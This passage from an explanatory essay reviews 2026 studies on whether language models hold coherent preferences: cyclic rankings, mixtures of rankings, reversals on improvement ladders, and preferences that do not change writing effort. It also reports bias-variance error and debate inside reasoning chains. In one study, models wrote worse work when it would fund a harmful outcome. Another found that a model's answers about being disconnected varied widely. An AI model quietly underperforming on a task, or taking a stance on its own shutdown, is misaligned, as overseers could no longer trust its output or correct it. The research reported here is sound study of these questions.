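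The shortfalls were too large in nearly every combination of model and task. Language models often favour an option because of its position or the wording of the question, so the researchers also analysed each wording and each order separately. In these separate analyses, the excess was significant for every model on every task.

However, the test rules out a single ranking only if the noise is the same for every option. Suppose the diner always values yoghurt at about 1 and cake at about 0, but is unsure about an unfamiliar pudding, which she values at 2 on average with a standard deviation of 3. She chooses the pudding over yoghurt 63 percent of the time, yoghurt over cake almost always, and the pudding over cake only 75 percent of the time. This is a large violation, even though she has a single ranking of pudding first, yoghurt second and cake last.

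Uneven noise cannot explain everything Chawla and colleagues found. GPT-OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete, so its preferences formed a cycle. Errors that are independent and equally likely in either direction can weaken a majority preference, but they cannot turn a single ranking into a cycle.

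Chawla and colleagues suggest that the cycles arise as they do in Condorcet's elections. Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the judgments of many human raters, so a model may contain several rankings. In the researchers' statistical model, each choice begins by selecting ranking k with probability πₖ. The chance of then choosing item i over item j is

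αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)),

where θᵢₖ is the item's score in that ranking and αₖ is the chance of picking at random. The effective number of rankings is

exp(−Σₖ πₖ log πₖ).

Two equally common rankings count as 2, whereas a pair used 90 and 10 percent of the time counts as only 1.38.

| Source of the choices | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
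| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

Gemma 4 31B had a single moral ranking, in which it protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. But it had about three rankings for jokes, so a model can have more than one set of preferences on some subjects even if it has only one on others.

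The human choices split into three rankings. The most common, with 59 percent of the weight, resembled Gemma's. Another, with 26 percent, placed doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. But these choices came from many people, so the figure of 2.57 includes disagreement between them and does not show that a typical person has two or three moral rankings.

A model with more rankings always fits the same data at least as well as one with fewer, as Kalai and colleagues showed for models with many selves. Chawla and colleagues therefore held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted the choices as well as or better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

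This is reasonable evidence that a single ranking is incomplete, but the exact counts are less certain. The predictions used at most five rankings, so DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the limit. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. It also had difficulty reaching a stable answer for DeepSeek-R1's jokes.

The factual tasks show that a model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 ranked 50 cities by population, it placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. The difference presumably doesn't come from parts of the model with conflicting preferences about Denver's size. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

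They also warn that they describe behaviour only "as if" preference rankings had generated it, and make no claim about the model's internal mechanism. Their method cannot distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across items. To show that the rankings exist as separate parts, researchers would need to find them in the network's internal activity or its written reasoning.

### Making an option better

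If a model's choices follow a utility function, they should also stay consistent when an option improves. A model that prefers A to B, and an improved A to the original, should prefer the improved A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this on outcomes from Mazeika's list. Another language model wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, and the researchers kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after checking them. The model being tested then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a weaker one.

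Across 16 model configurations, the models put two steps of the same ladder in the right order 97 percent of the time. But on average, only 59.5 percent of comparisons between a ladder and an outside statement were free of reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80 percent with reasoning on. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text scored lowest, at 10 percent.

A ladder fails if it contains a single dip, so the average makes the models look less consistent than they are. If each of the six steps independently had an 8 percent chance of a reversal, only about 61 percent of ladders would pass. Ajayi and colleagues found that rising curves fitted the results closely, with an average R² of 0.93, and that the step helped to predict held-out choices. The models evidently responded to the improvements, but not reliably enough to follow a single ranking at every step.

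The results do not support the claim that coherence comes with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25 percent, the larger Mini 54 percent and the full GPT-5.4 41 percent. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60 percent, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

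Reasoning made more difference within this family. It raised Nano's score to 58 percent, Mini's to 74 and the full model's to 59. But a model can pass by giving the same answer at every step, because the test penalises only decreases. Opus 4.6 had flat curves, and with reasoning on it showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58 percent of comparisons, the lowest share of any configuration. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from firmer answers that respond less to the improvements at each step.

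Reversals were most common on contested subjects. Opus 4.6 without reasoning passed 93 percent of comparisons about life and species, but only 43 percent of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data, which fits Chawla's explanation. It also fits shard theory, since each comparison could activate a different influence.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also found inconsistency in amounts of money. They described a traveller's tastes to six language models and asked what she would pay for various flights. If a model's answers are $300 for one flight and $200 for another, it should also answer that she would be indifferent between them when the first costs $100 more. The answers to the two kinds of question often disagreed, and no single set of dollar values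 fitted them. These judgments were about someone else's preferences, so they do not show that the models' own preferences conflict.

### A ranking of moral wrongs

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a transitivity test that gave less support to the idea of several rankings. Wasson and colleagues showed five language models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse wrong. The stories covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. With reasoning switched off, the researchers took the probability of each answer from the model's prediction of its first word.

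They compared each set with three descriptions of an agent.

- It has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair. This fitted 60 percent of the sets.
- It has one ranking and follows it at least 90 percent of the time on every pair. This fitted 13 percent.
- It has several rankings and draws one at random for each choice. This fitted 22 percent.

The first figure is more impressive than it looks, because chance would rarely produce a ranking. Seven kinds of wrong make 21 pairs, and if a coin flip had decided the more common answer for each pair, the results would have formed a ranking only about once in 416 times. The models' choices therefore have a good deal of order, although the models seldom follow it firmly.

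A mixture of rankings is more flexible than a single ranking but fits fewer sets, because the single-ranking test checks only which answer is more common, while the mixture has to match the probabilities. Suppose a model judges A worse than B 90 percent of the time, B worse than C 90 percent of the time, and A worse than C 60 percent of the time. The majority answers form a ranking. But any ranking that makes C worse than A must also make B worse than A or C worse than B. The model gives each of those answers only 10 percent of the time, so a mixture could make C worse than A at most 20 percent of the time, while the model does so 40 percent of the time.

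Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least serious in Grok's ranking.

These inconsistencies mostly disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all levels of severity and both orders. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, so it was not one these models applied in any particular situation.

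### How the results fit together

Pooling probably explains part of the disagreement between Wasson and Chawla. Chawla and colleagues tested each wording and order separately for violations, but their mixtures seem to describe the choices from all wordings and orders together. If a model's ranking of the options changes when their order is reversed, the pooled choices will look like a mixture of two rankings, each tied to one way of asking the question. Shard theory may predict this dependence on context, but the order of the options is a much less interesting context than the presence of a friend.

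The two studies also set different standards. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture of rankings could account for the probabilities in every pair. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without accounting for every pair. The studies also tested different models, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

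Mazeika's result is also compatible with the ladder results. A utility function can predict most of a model's choices if the model reliably prefers very good outcomes to very bad ones, even if it is inconsistent about outcomes that are close together or that pit one contested value against another. How coherent a model seems therefore depends partly on which outcomes it is asked to compare. It is easy to be consistent about investments described by two numbers, but questions about religious freedom and personal liberty involve many more considerations, and the wording can affect which ones the model weighs.

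On a moderate reading, language models have fairly stable broad preferences, but the details depend on context. This is a weaker claim than coherence, which requires one utility function to predict even the close choices. It is also weaker than the claim that a model is a parliament of subagents, because none of these studies tracked a particular ranking across tasks and showed that it kept directing the model toward the same goals.

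### Preferences that do not motivate

A model might have a consistent ranking and still not act on it outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) began *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by measuring seven language models' preferences among religions, animal species, countries and policies. For the first three categories, the options were lives saved in each group. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, so these models looked highly coherent by Mazeika's method.

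Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. They used an outcome the model had ranked high for one version and one it had ranked low for the other. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces without being told which outcome each was written for.

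| What the instructions compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome with a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome with no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. But the appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement.

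The results for harmful outcomes show that the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid helping with them. The models may have learned a specific response to harmful requests without comparing how much they value different outcomes.

The experiment does not prove that the measured preferences are meaningless. A conscientious doctor treats patients equally well whichever charity receives the fee, even if she has strong views about charities. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore guide which outcomes a model chooses but not how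 hard it works. An agent that pursued one goal in everything it did would be more likely to try harder when more was at stake.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different kind of inconsistency. They gave language models the same problem many times and divided the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

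Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If a model always picks the same wrong option, all of its error comes from bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The same pattern appeared across attempts at the same problem, so the fact that harder problems need more reasoning does not fully explain it. On science questions and programming tasks, longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but variance made up a larger share of their error.

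As Qwen3 models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model has become less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, so variance makes up a quarter of its error. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2 is better on both measures, but variance makes up two thirds of its error. Hägele and colleagues found this kind of pattern in small networks trained to imitate a step-by-step optimiser. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, as if the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

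Variance in errors is different from inconsistency in preferences. A student who repeats a long calculation may make a different mistake each time, even though she always wants the right answer. Conversely, Alex's circular preferences among the three computers never varied, which is what let a dealer exploit them. Most of Hägele's tasks had right answers, so they mainly measured how reliably a model reaches a target set by someone else.

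The safety questions come closer to measuring preferences. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. This suggests that the model had no settled response. However, for open-ended answers the researchers measured differences between texts, and two texts can differ without expressing different wishes.

Averaging several attempts reduced variance roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced variance's share of the error in most cases, but that share rose much more when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same problem. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget probably helps by letting a model backtrack and correct its mistakes. Without correction, they expect variance to build up over a long series of steps. Correction is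 harder when the model acts in the world, because it often cannot undo an action and try again.

### Debate inside a chain of reasoning

Some models seem to correct their mistakes by arguing with themselves. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim and colleagues found that when models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning before answering, the text often resembles a conversation between different lines of thought, with questions or objections followed by answers. This pattern was more common in models trained to reason than in ordinary chat models. It also became more common when the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers.

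Training rewarded the whole model for its answer, and internal disagreement grew because it helped. This resembles Livnat and Pippenger's finding that the best design for a single purpose can contain conflict. But the voices in such a debate need not be subagents. A mathematician looks for flaws in her own proof because she wants it to be right. To show that the voices have different preferences, researchers would have to find one that consistently argued for the same outcome across many problems, even when this made the final answer worse.
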